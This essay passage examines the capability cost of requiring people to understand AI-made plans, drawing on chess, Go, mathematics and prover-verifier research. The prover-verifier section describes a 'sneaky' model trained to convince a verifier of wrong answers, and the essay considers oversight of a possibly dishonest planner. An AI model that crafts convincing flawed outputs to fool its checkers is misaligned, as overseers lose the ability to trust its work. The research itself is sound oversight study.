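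Problems appeared within a day. A sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others, and OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI says its own audit found the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

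Those are also the results for which readability matters most. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean proof would give mathematicians good reason to believe the theorem in a paper like that, but without one they can neither follow the argument nor rely on a machine check.

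### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. Suppose the planner supplies a Lean proof that, under its programme, the average outage will never exceed ten minutes. The formal statement defines the average as the total minutes of outage reported, divided by the number of substations that report. If the programme disconnects all the reporting equipment, both numbers are zero. Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, so the average is zero and the proof is correct even if the capital has no power for a week.

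A reviewer could find this mistake by reading the definition, without looking at the proof. A proof may run to thousands of lines while the statement and its definitions take up a page, so proof checking can greatly reduce how much the panel has to understand. The panel still has to understand the statement to know what the proof guarantees.

A theorem about the grid is also limited by its model of the grid, which includes equations for the generators and assumptions about how fast the relays respond. Suppose the panel has a correct proof that all the generators stay in step when the relays trip after 0.3 seconds. If a dozen old relays take 0.6 seconds, the grid may still fail. Checking the proof wouldn't reveal this, so the engineers would have to test the relays.

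## The case for teaching people what the AI has discovered

A proof checker can assure the panel that a result is correct, but it teaches the engineers nothing about power grids. People who hold the fourth view would rather teach them. The capability cost depends on the best plan people understand, so teaching them to understand better plans can reduce it. In the earlier example, the restriction cost the country 2 billion dollars because the panel could not follow the best programme. If the planner could spend six months teaching the engineers what they were missing, the country would pay for the teaching and then get that programme.

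The case for teaching people what an AI has discovered for itself depends on whether they can learn it. Much of the evidence comes from board games, where programs have been better than people for years and researchers can measure how well somebody plays.

### Finding new ideas in a chess program

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero uses and people do not, and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, but it still has a good deal in common with human players. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the program's internal activity.

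AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores possible continuations. For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers, written as a second list, *v*, that gives each activation a weight. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

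To find concepts that nobody had named, they compared the continuation AlphaZero liked best with others it had considered and rejected. If it preferred a continuation because of some concept, that concept should score higher there:

v · zₜ⁺ > v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here *z*⁺ is the activations along the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ is those along a rejected one. The inequality is reversed when a plan aims to avoid something. Many lists of weights could meet these conditions, so the team chose the list with the smallest sum of absolute values. This sets most weights to zero and leaves out irrelevant information. The method misses any concept that the network does not store in this additive form.

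The search produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ideas that worked in only one position, so the team filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the full-strength program's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The team trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the others. Students taught this way improved more than students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play training. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

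The second filter was for novelty. The team extracted basic patterns of activation from grandmasters' games and, separately, from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns could reconstruct it more accurately than an equal number of human ones, no matter how many were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. Passing the second filter shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but a human may still have thought of it before.

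### Four grandmasters

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them, or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

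| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where a black pawn could attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes White an extra move, but the pawn's advance leaves Black's king exposed. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before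 the lesson and two of four afterwards.

The study had no control group for the grandmasters, although the team did compare lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions when the students were neural networks. Any dozen of AlphaZero's stranger moves might have helped the grandmasters as much, by prompting them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They also say the puzzles varied in difficulty.

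The result is also statistically less certain than Schut and colleagues report. They give an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.3, because eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

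The scoring is a bigger problem for the panel. The grandmasters earned a point when they chose the same move as AlphaZero. That is reasonable for chess puzzles, because AlphaZero is far stronger than any human and there is no reason to expect its moves to mislead anyone. If the panel's engineers took a similar test on the grid, a high score would show only that they had learned to agree with the planner. The restriction exists in case the planner is wrong or dishonest, so the test would have to mark the engineers' answers against something else, such as results from a simulated grid that the planner did not build.

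The grandmasters also learned without verbal explanations, and the team had trouble putting the concepts into words. The team describes the concept behind the bishop move as roughly exploiting an opponent's weaknesses while improving one's own pieces, and warns that this may not capture it fully. A grandmaster who can apply the concept but not state it is in the same position as the control-room operator who learned from a simulator.

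*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes using a language model as the tutor. The model would give examples of a concept and write quizzes to find gaps in the person's understanding. The final test would be to predict whether the concept was present in new positions. This is closer to a reviewer's job than finding the best move, because the panel has to judge plans rather than invent them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) expresses a similar hope that people will learn faster from models that can explain their reasoning in English.

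### Whether Go players learned or memorised

The grandmasters studied for a short time, but professional Go players have now had about a decade to learn from AI. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to calculate a Decision Quality Index for each move:

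index = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

with both win rates in percentage points. If KataGo's choice would win 55% of the time and the player's choice 52%, the move scores 97.

Professional Go players improved little from 1950 to 2016. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol that year and strong programs became available in 2017, the quality of their moves rose sharply. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their data, and these novel moves began to come earlier. Before AI, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which reduced the difference to about 0.10 points.

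Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players could have achieved much of this by memorising what the programs play. They removed the 40% or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer help, had improved too. So had moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the historical record, so that a move copied from those games would no longer count as novel, and the rise in novelty barely changed.

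These tests make it unlikely that players only recited sequences. But the study covered just the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had suggested that players learned mostly about the opening. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* claims that play after move 60 has not improved at all, and that the gains come from a stage where people can mimic AI. The commenter asks for evidence that players understand the moves well enough to keep playing as well once they are on their own.

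There is some mixed evidence about the later stages. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how much the fights on the board depended on one another. They had KataGo predict who would control each point at the end, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas changed together. Their measure of "tension" is high when many of these links are strong, so that one move affects several fights.

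Games after 2016 had consistently more tension over the first 200 moves than games from 2000 to 2015, so the change in style went beyond openings. But the increase began after 2008, years before AlphaGo, when much weaker programs were appearing. More complicated play also isn't necessarily better. In balanced positions, human errors still rose steadily through the late middle of the game, while the error rates of a group of AI programs seemed to stay low. Players appear to have learned to enter positions that they still find hard to handle.

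Players' training habits don't show whether they understand the AI's moves or have only memorized them. Professionals now train daily with programs such as KataGo and copy the moves they suggest, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Live in the Future reports that the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the program's move 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. He also rearranges the stones on the screen to work out why the program prefers a move. He is trying to understand the moves, but memorization alone could produce the same percentage.

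Another comment on the LessWrong post warns that an AI's move can seem obvious once a player has seen it, because the player already knows it must be good. This feeling does not help anyone find such a move in the next game. Reviewers don't have to find moves, but an engineer reviewing a plan might agree with each of the planner's measures only because the planner proposed it. Examiners could test for this by mixing in some measures that the planner had rejected, without telling her which they were.

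The evidence from Go seems to point to something between memory and understanding. Players can apply what they learned to openings they have never seen, but nobody has shown that they can do the same in the fights that follow. General lessons about openings may be easier to learn.

### A lesson from a mathematics problem

In mathematics, people can show they understand an AI's idea by proving that it works and then extending it. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist, had been stuck for weeks on a problem about routes through a cube of *m* × *m* × *m* points. From each point, a one-way street leads to the next point in each of three directions, and a street that leaves one face of the cube re-enters at the opposite face. The task is to divide all the streets into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. For *m* = 3, that means dividing 81 streets into three trips of 27.

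cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 solved the problem in an hour. More precisely, it found a rule that works when *m* is odd. Knuth then wrote the proof himself. He also generalised the rule and found that there are exactly 760 solutions of the same kind. This is better evidence of understanding than any score in the chess or Go studies, because Knuth answered a question that the model's solution had left open. A later note, *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, gives a different solution for odd *m* with an even simpler rule.

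Claude did less well when *m* was even. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, it found solutions for *m* = 4, 6 and 8 but saw no pattern in them. Anyone could check these solutions by following the routes, but they contained no general idea to teach. In a separate session on even *m*, Claude got stuck after about four hours. Later, Ho Boon Suan used another AI model to write a program that produced solutions for every even *m* from 8 to at least 200, and GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof that the program's rule always works.

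That proof, *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude's Cycles* (2026), begins with an idea people can learn. If the cube is cut into slices by the sum of a point's three coordinates, the rule is trivial on all but two slices, and those two join many short loops into the three long trips. Finding this idea took further work after the first solutions. OpenAI's released manuscripts suggest that a teachable idea won't always be found promptly, since at least one mathematician found one of the company's solutions unintelligible.

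A planner might likewise have found its relay settings by trying millions of combinations, and have no general explanation to give the engineers. The engineers would then have to wait until a person or another AI system worked out why the settings perform well.

### Whether people could keep up

Even if people can learn any one discovery, the AI may make new ones faster than they can learn them. If the planner produced 20 useful ideas a year and the engineers could learn five, they would be 75 ideas behind after five years. The capability lost to the restriction could keep growing even with excellent teaching.

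The problem is smaller than the number of ideas suggests, because some ideas are much more useful than others. If five of the 20 ideas accounted for most of the benefit, the engineers could learn those and lose little by ignoring the rest. A single idea can also make many plans understandable. An engineer who learns why a grid without heavy rotors leaves less time to react can follow the new settings at all 400 substations, and much of the next programme as well. Teaching is therefore more useful when planners keep reusing a few principles than when each plan depends on its own details.

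None of the studies measures how fast experts can learn in a way that would settle this. The grandmasters were busy, so Schut and colleagues gave them a fixed amount of time, but think unlimited time might have led to deeper insights. The neural-network students learned quickly from well-chosen examples, but they were earlier versions of their teacher and shared its design and much of its knowledge, an advantage people don't have. People also retire, so a country that relied on trained reviewers would have to keep teaching new ones what the old ones knew.

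### Ideas that nobody could learn

The first filter in the chess study used another version of AlphaZero as the student, and many of the candidate concepts may have been of no general use. Its rejection of 97.6% of them therefore doesn't show that people can't learn that share of what AlphaZero knows. The grandmasters' failure to improve on five concepts is also weak evidence that those concepts are beyond people. With about four puzzles before the lesson and four after it, a player could easily learn a concept and still solve no more puzzles than before.

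The study could also have missed the hardest ideas, because it looked for concepts with a simple form inside the network and kept only those that another system could learn from a few examples. Schut and colleagues add that a plan may rest on several concepts at once, while their method looks for one. A person might understand each of ten ideas but be unable to track how they all interact in one position.

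Reviewers can work around some limits on human learning. They can extend their memory with paper and software, as engineers do now, and divide the work among a team if the team also checks how the parts interact. But a planner's judgement might depend on thousands of small considerations that each matter little and can't be usefully summarised. Teaching would not help there, because any explanation short enough to learn would leave out most of the reasons. Nobody knows how many valuable plans are like this, though the grandmaster study suggests that people can learn at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas.

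### Relying on a few trained experts

Schut and colleagues chose world-class players because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn such ideas. They think other players might need different teaching. If the same is true of power grids, perhaps only a dozen engineers in the country could learn to follow the planner's best programme.

A dozen engineers could be enough to meet the comprehension requirement, since only named reviewers with stated training, not the public, have to understand the programme. People already fly in airliners that only specialists understand. The energy minister and the voters would know the programme was sound only because the engineers had told them.

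But people can check an airliner's specialists against other specialists and decades of flights. The grid engineers would have a shorter record, and if they had all learned from the planner, they might share its mistakes. An AI teacher can have serious blind spots even when it is far better than its students. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes a program that researchers trained to beat KataGo. The program tricked KataGo into deciding too early that it had won, using moves that even a middling human player could counter. A student who had only copied KataGo might have missed this weakness.

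So at least some of the experts should learn from people or from AI systems other than the planner, and write the questions for the experts the planner taught. That would take longer and need more experts than a single course. The panel would also have to find people willing to spend years learning a plan well enough to argue against it.

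## How large the capability cost is

The restriction is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the value it gives up. Suppose the best opaque plan is worth 100 if it works, and the best plan the panel understands is worth 60. A disaster takes 10,000 off the value of either, and plans that the panel understands end in disaster once in 1,000 times. On average, the understood plan is then worth

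60 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 50

If opaque plans end in disaster with probability *p*, the opaque plan is worth 100 − 10,000*p* on average, which is less than 50 whenever *p* is above 0.5%. So the restriction pays if opaque plans go wrong more often than about once in 200 times. The same calculation works for other numbers:

break-even probability = probability that an understood plan goes wrong + (difference in value ÷ cost of a disaster)

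| Assumption changed | Break-even probability for opaque plans |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50% |
| Understood plan worth 95 | 0.15% |
| Understood plan worth 30 | 0.80% |
| Disaster costs 1,000 | 4.10% |
| Disaster costs 100,000 | 0.14% |
| Understood plans go wrong once in 200 times | 0.90% |

When a disaster would cause a very large loss, the difference in value between the plans hardly matters. If the loss would be 100,000, an opaque plan worth 40 more justifies only 0.04 percentage points of extra risk. But with a loss that large, the understood plan would lose 40 on average, so the panel should reject both plans and look for something safer.

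The formula also shows that the restriction is worthwhile only if understanding makes plans safer. With the original numbers, understood plans must go wrong at least 0.4 percentage points less often than opaque ones. If reviewers mistakenly believe they understand the plans they approve, those plans may go wrong as often as opaque ones, in which case the country gives up 40 with no gain in safety.

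Nobody has measured these probabilities for ambitious plans. Researchers have measured the difference in value, but on much simpler tasks than rebuilding a power grid.

### The legibility tax

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a capability cost in school mathematics, using models of the GPT-4 generation (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). They first trained a model by rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and largely unintelligible, working through each problem in several ways. They then tried to train a model whose solutions would be both correct and checkable.

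Their definition of checkability involves a prover, which writes solutions, and a weaker verifier, which scores each solution from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). It has two parts:

- *Completeness*: for every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind might write, including one that is trying to fool it.

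A panel is complete if it approves every good plan, and sound if it can't be persuaded to approve a bad one. Neural networks can't meet either condition perfectly, so the team aimed for a prover that was usually right and a verifier that withstood a limited set of attacks.

Kirchner and colleagues trained both models through a game with several rounds. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then practised two roles, earning reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The next round's verifier trained on the sneaky prover's latest solutions. They also prove that if provers could be any function, this game would have a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness can both hold, but real training has no such guarantee.

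In one problem, Tom and Jerry share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. They need 2.875 gallons, so they buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky prover wrote a tidy solution whose only error was giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25. Rounding that up gave four gallons, and a final answer of $100 each.

Over successive rounds, sneaky provers needed more training to produce solutions that fooled the verifier. This happened when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. The team suspects that a verifier can be too weak to check a prover at all, but they couldn't rule out badly chosen training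 settings as the cause.

### Judging a solution in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether people could check the solutions. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, for up to four hours per person, and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors became slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained only for correctness. They became faster and more accurate with each round on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these about as well as solutions from the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. The helpful prover also solved many more problems than the original model.

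But the checkable model was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, at about 60% compared with 80%, according to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. This loss is the *legibility tax*. If the value of plans fell in the same proportion, the best plan that humans fully understand in the earlier example would be worth 75 instead of 60, and the break-even probability would drop from 0.5% to 0.35%. These figures are only an illustration, because a second-best grid still delivers electricity, while a wrong answer to a school problem is worth nothing.

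Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated the tax, because the prover had to use the same text both to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. They suggest letting one model reason freely and having another write up the result. On the other hand, the tax may be larger outside school problems, which have short, standard solutions and are probably unusually easy to explain.

The evidence on deception is weaker. The contractors found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot study with ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

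### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kim and Lee tried the suggested division of labour. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them, while keeping the final answer the same. A sneaky version of the translator wrote convincing arguments for wrong answers, so that the verifier would learn to reject such arguments.

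| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 school problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

The loss in capability almost disappeared. If the same were true of plans, a government could use the strongest planner available and have a second system explain its proposals. The government would then lose only the resources spent on explanations and the value of any plans that nobody could explain.

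The 22.3% figure probably makes the older method look worse than it is. The checkable model kept about three-quarters of the other model's accuracy in OpenAI's experiment, but only about two-fifths in Kim and Lee's. Kim and Lee note that their version of the older method did not reason before writing its proof, which may account for some of the loss. They also used much weaker models, including a 2023 version of Llama 2 for the solver and the translator.

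Kim and Lee ran no study with people, so nobody knows whether the translations were easier for humans to check. They observe only that the samples generally became shorter and better organised. Both methods also need an answer key for training, for example to penalise the translator for being convincing when the solver was wrong. No such key exists for tasks like rebuilding a power grid.

Even a perfect translation might not contain the solver's real reasons. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, and 99.8% of translations met this standard. The translator could still have reached that answer by a different route. This doesn't matter when calculating the cost of painting a room, because a valid calculation is valid whoever thought of it, but it does if the panel also wants to know why the planner proposed the relay measure.

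### Whether stronger models are easier to follow

The tax would matter less if models became clearer as they improved. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this with 12 open models and 84,396 examples of their reasoning on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave two much weaker models the first part of a stronger model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and asked them to finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer parts to measure how useful the reasoning was to the weaker models.

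More accurate models tended to produce slightly less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of the problems correctly but ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness. Controlling for reasoning length hardly changed the correlation.

However, Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so a model can do well on both. None of these models had been trained specifically to help weaker readers, so the study doesn't show how much such training would reduce accuracy. It does suggest that developers can't expect reasoning to become clear on its own as models improve.

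The readers were also small language models, which may need different help than people do. Models that were useful to these readers often wrote thousands of words and repeated themselves, and a tired human reviewer might prefer something shorter. Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that the measure predicts how well weak models can check mathematical and logical reasoning, though it was less predictive for reasoning that depends on facts.

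### Longer plans with clearer goals

In automated planning, a computer can directly measure how much efficiency a plan gives up by comparing its length with that of the shortest plan. Persiani and Hellström (2026) made this comparison for nine standard planning problems in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*. Here "legible" again means only that an observer can easily tell a plan's goal. In their example, a rescue robot climbs over obstacles instead of taking the easy route past other rooms, so that its commander can see which room it is heading for.

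For each task, they generated up to 200 plans for the same goal. A simulated observer estimated which of four possible goals each plan was pursuing, and the program chose the plan that made the right goal clearest. They could also subtract a penalty for length. This table compares the chosen plans with the shortest ones for five of the tasks, when the program generated 200 plans and the observer could see every action:

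| Task | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages | 3.08 times | 3.21 times | 1.43 times | 1.17 times |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 times | 6.24 times | 1.24 times | 2.54 times |
| Ferrying cars | 1.58 times | 1.30 times | 1.16 times | 1.08 times |
| Kitchen tasks | 1.43 times | 1.26 times | 1.16 times | 1.11 times |
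| Moving through a grid | 1.03 times | 1.35 times | 1.00 times | 1.22 times |

In a package-delivery task, the program could make its goal considerably clearer with a plan 17% longer than the shortest one. Making the goal as clear as possible more than tripled the plan's length. In a grid-navigation task, the longer plans were hardly any clearer. The most extreme plans sometimes repeated actions in loops because those actions pointed to the right goal.

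These figures don't measure how much capability is lost by requiring people to understand a plan, because no people took part and an observer can recognise a plan's goal without understanding why the plan will work. But the same pattern might hold for that requirement. The panel could find that little capability is lost if it has to trace every effect that might cut off 10,000 people, but a great deal is lost if the threshold is 100.

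### A weaker engine that makes a better partner

A plan's value also depends on the people who have to work with it afterwards. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied this with teams of chess programs. The ordinary team paired Leela, a strong open-source program based on AlphaZero, with Maia, a weaker program that imitates human players. This version of Maia imitated players who were better than only about 20% of those on the site Lichess. Before every move, a coin toss decided which program would play it, and the two could not communicate.

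Leela sometimes reached positions that were winning for a player as strong as itself but too difficult for Maia, its weak partner. Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives to Leela that took the weak partner into account. The most successful looked ahead one move by each side and averaged over which teammate might make each move. Its team took 66.5% of the points against Leela's team, which had an identical weak partner. Playing alone against Leela, the program took only 14%.

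Another alternative was Maia with a search added. Playing alone against Leela, it scored 0.5% of the points, but its team still beat Leela's. A team with a second copy of Maia in the strong player's place did not win, so being weak and similar to the partner was not enough to win.

Part of the advantage came from setting traps for the opposing team's weak player, and a grid programme has no opposing team. Success in these games, which were played entirely by programs, also depended on knowing the partner. The researchers tried the most successful method with programs that each imitated one of 23 human players, and it typically won 53.3% of the points. Teams designed around Maia lost when a different kind of weak program replaced it.

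The study still suggests that comparing plans on paper can exaggerate the capability cost. Engineers will have to run and repair the new grid during storms that the planner didn't foresee. If an opaque design leaves them unable to respond well, it may be worth 70 instead of the 100 it would be worth with the planner in charge. If the plan they understand is worth 60, the capability cost would be 10 instead of 40.

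Hamade and colleagues call a move interpretable if a weaker player can follow it up effectively. But Maia could do that without understanding why its partner chose the move, so a partner-friendly move is not necessarily one the partner understands.

### Simple models that lose little accuracy

Some researchers doubt that the restriction usually reduces capability much. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a "myth" that people must give up accuracy to get a model they can understand (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, 2018). Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful entries, such as a table of people's ages and past arrests. She argues that simple rules often predict about as well as a neural network on such data.

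One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. The records included handwritten-style trouble reports and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the methods' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models' results, correcting mistakes in the data and trying again. The most accurate models they found used only a few meaningful factors.

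Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. Requiring more information also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

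*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey that she co-wrote, says that limiting a model to very few factors almost always reduces accuracy to some degree, especially when the model is extremely small. But it also says there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two studies by other researchers. In the first, which covered 16 classification tasks from drug research, opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited amount. The second, which covered public-policy problems, found no direct trade-off.

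*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) also gives a theoretical reason why the cost can vary so much. It treats interpretability as a limit on which models a computer may choose, and shows that this limit can reduce accuracy, leave it unchanged or improve it. The best model in the restricted set can't be more accurate than the best in the full set. But a computer has to choose using limited data, and with fewer options it is less likely to pick a model that fits the data only by luck.

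The same could happen with plans. The best available plan is always at least as good as the best plan that people understand, but the planner may not find it. If the planner compares a billion strange plans in an imperfect simulator, the highest-scoring one may exploit a flaw in the simulator. A planner limited to plans that people understand might then choose a better one.

However, Rudin's examples, such as predicting which cable will fail, are much easier than the panel's problem of choosing 100 measures that depend on one another. A few readable rules may be enough to make such predictions but useless for choosing the measures. Rudin allows that some important decisions might require a complete black box, although she had not come across such a decision.

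### Thirty minutes per plan

The capability cost also includes the reviewers' time. Suppose a company runs 30,000 AI agents, each of which submits one plan a day, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to understand a plan. The reviews take

30,000 × 0.5 hours = 15,000 hours a day

If each reviewer works eight hours a day, the company needs 1,875 full-time reviewers, or one for every 16 agents. If the agents also work at weekends and the reviewers don't, it needs 2,625. If every plan takes two working days to understand, the company needs 60,000 reviewers, twice as many as there are agents.

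Whether human review is expensive depends on the plan. At $150,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work, a reviewer costs $37.50 per half-hour review. That is trivial for a plan to replace a substation, but more than many small tasks are worth. If a plan could do at most $100 of damage, the review would have to lower the chance of that damage by at least 37.5 percentage points to pay for itself.

A company could save time by having people approve one general plan for many similar actions. The panel might approve one procedure for changing relays, which agents could then use at all 400 substations. The panel would have to check that the substations are similar enough, since a dozen old relays could make the procedure unsafe. A company could also require people to understand a plan only if it might do serious harm, but someone would have to identify those plans without studying all of them.

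The delay caused by human review can matter more than the reviewers' salaries. An agent might take two minutes to write a plan for restoring power after a storm, but the city would stay dark for another half hour while a reviewer read it. In such emergencies, reviewers would do better to approve a set of responses in advance.

### Plans beyond human experts

None of these studies measured the cost when a system that plans better than human experts makes open-ended plans. They used tasks whose results can be checked: school mathematics has an answer key, chess has a winner, and a computer can calculate the shortest way to stack blocks. Nobody knows what the best possible grid programme is, so nobody can say how far short of it the best programme that humans can fully understand would fall.

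The existing figures are also a poor guide to how the capability loss will change as planners improve. If a translator can explain nearly every good plan, the restriction may add little beyond the work of producing explanations, but the loss may keep growing if better plans increasingly depend on thousands of small considerations. Kirchner and colleagues' failure with the smallest verifier is consistent with the second possibility, though one unstable training run on school problems is weak evidence. Byrnes's claim that the loss could be unbounded rests on argument alone, and MONA's experiments used tasks that people could easily follow.

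Go would allow a more direct test. A professional could review the moves of a program stronger than any human and veto each one whose purpose they could not correctly explain, even after hearing the best explanation another system could give. The program would then play its next choice. The share of games it lost to an unrestricted copy of itself would measure how much the restriction weakens a planner that is better than human experts. Researchers could repeat the test with stronger programs to see whether the loss grows. The test would still involve a goal that people can state exactly, which plans for a country seldom have.

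## What state planners' demand for legibility cost

Governments have carried out many national plans that officials found easy to understand, and some did enormous harm. The political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott collected cases in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that officials can govern only what they can understand. To tax a village, they must know who lives there and who owns which field, but local customs are too varied for officials in the capital to follow. So they record a few simple facts and ignore everything else. The worst damage comes when they change the village to match their records, because the village may have depended on the details they ignored.

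Scott also uses the word "legibility", but he means how easily officials can understand a forest, a city or a population, whereas the comprehension requirement concerns reviewers understanding a plan.

### A forest that officials could count

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from timber. Their forests also gave peasants firewood, fodder, game and medicinal plants, but these brought in little revenue and hardly appeared in the accounts. Scott describes how assistants walked through a forest with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and hammered a nail of the matching colour into every trunk. Officials subtracted the nails left over from the number they started with to learn how many trees of each size they had. They then estimated the volume of timber from tables based on a standard tree.

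Foresters then changed the forest itself, clearing mixed woods and replanting them with one species, usually Norway spruce or Scotch pine, in straight rows of trees of the same age. Officials could now calculate how much timber a forest held from a few numbers, and unskilled workers could plant and cut the trees. The economist Brad DeLong, reviewing Scott's book in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), says that forest owners did well for about the first century.

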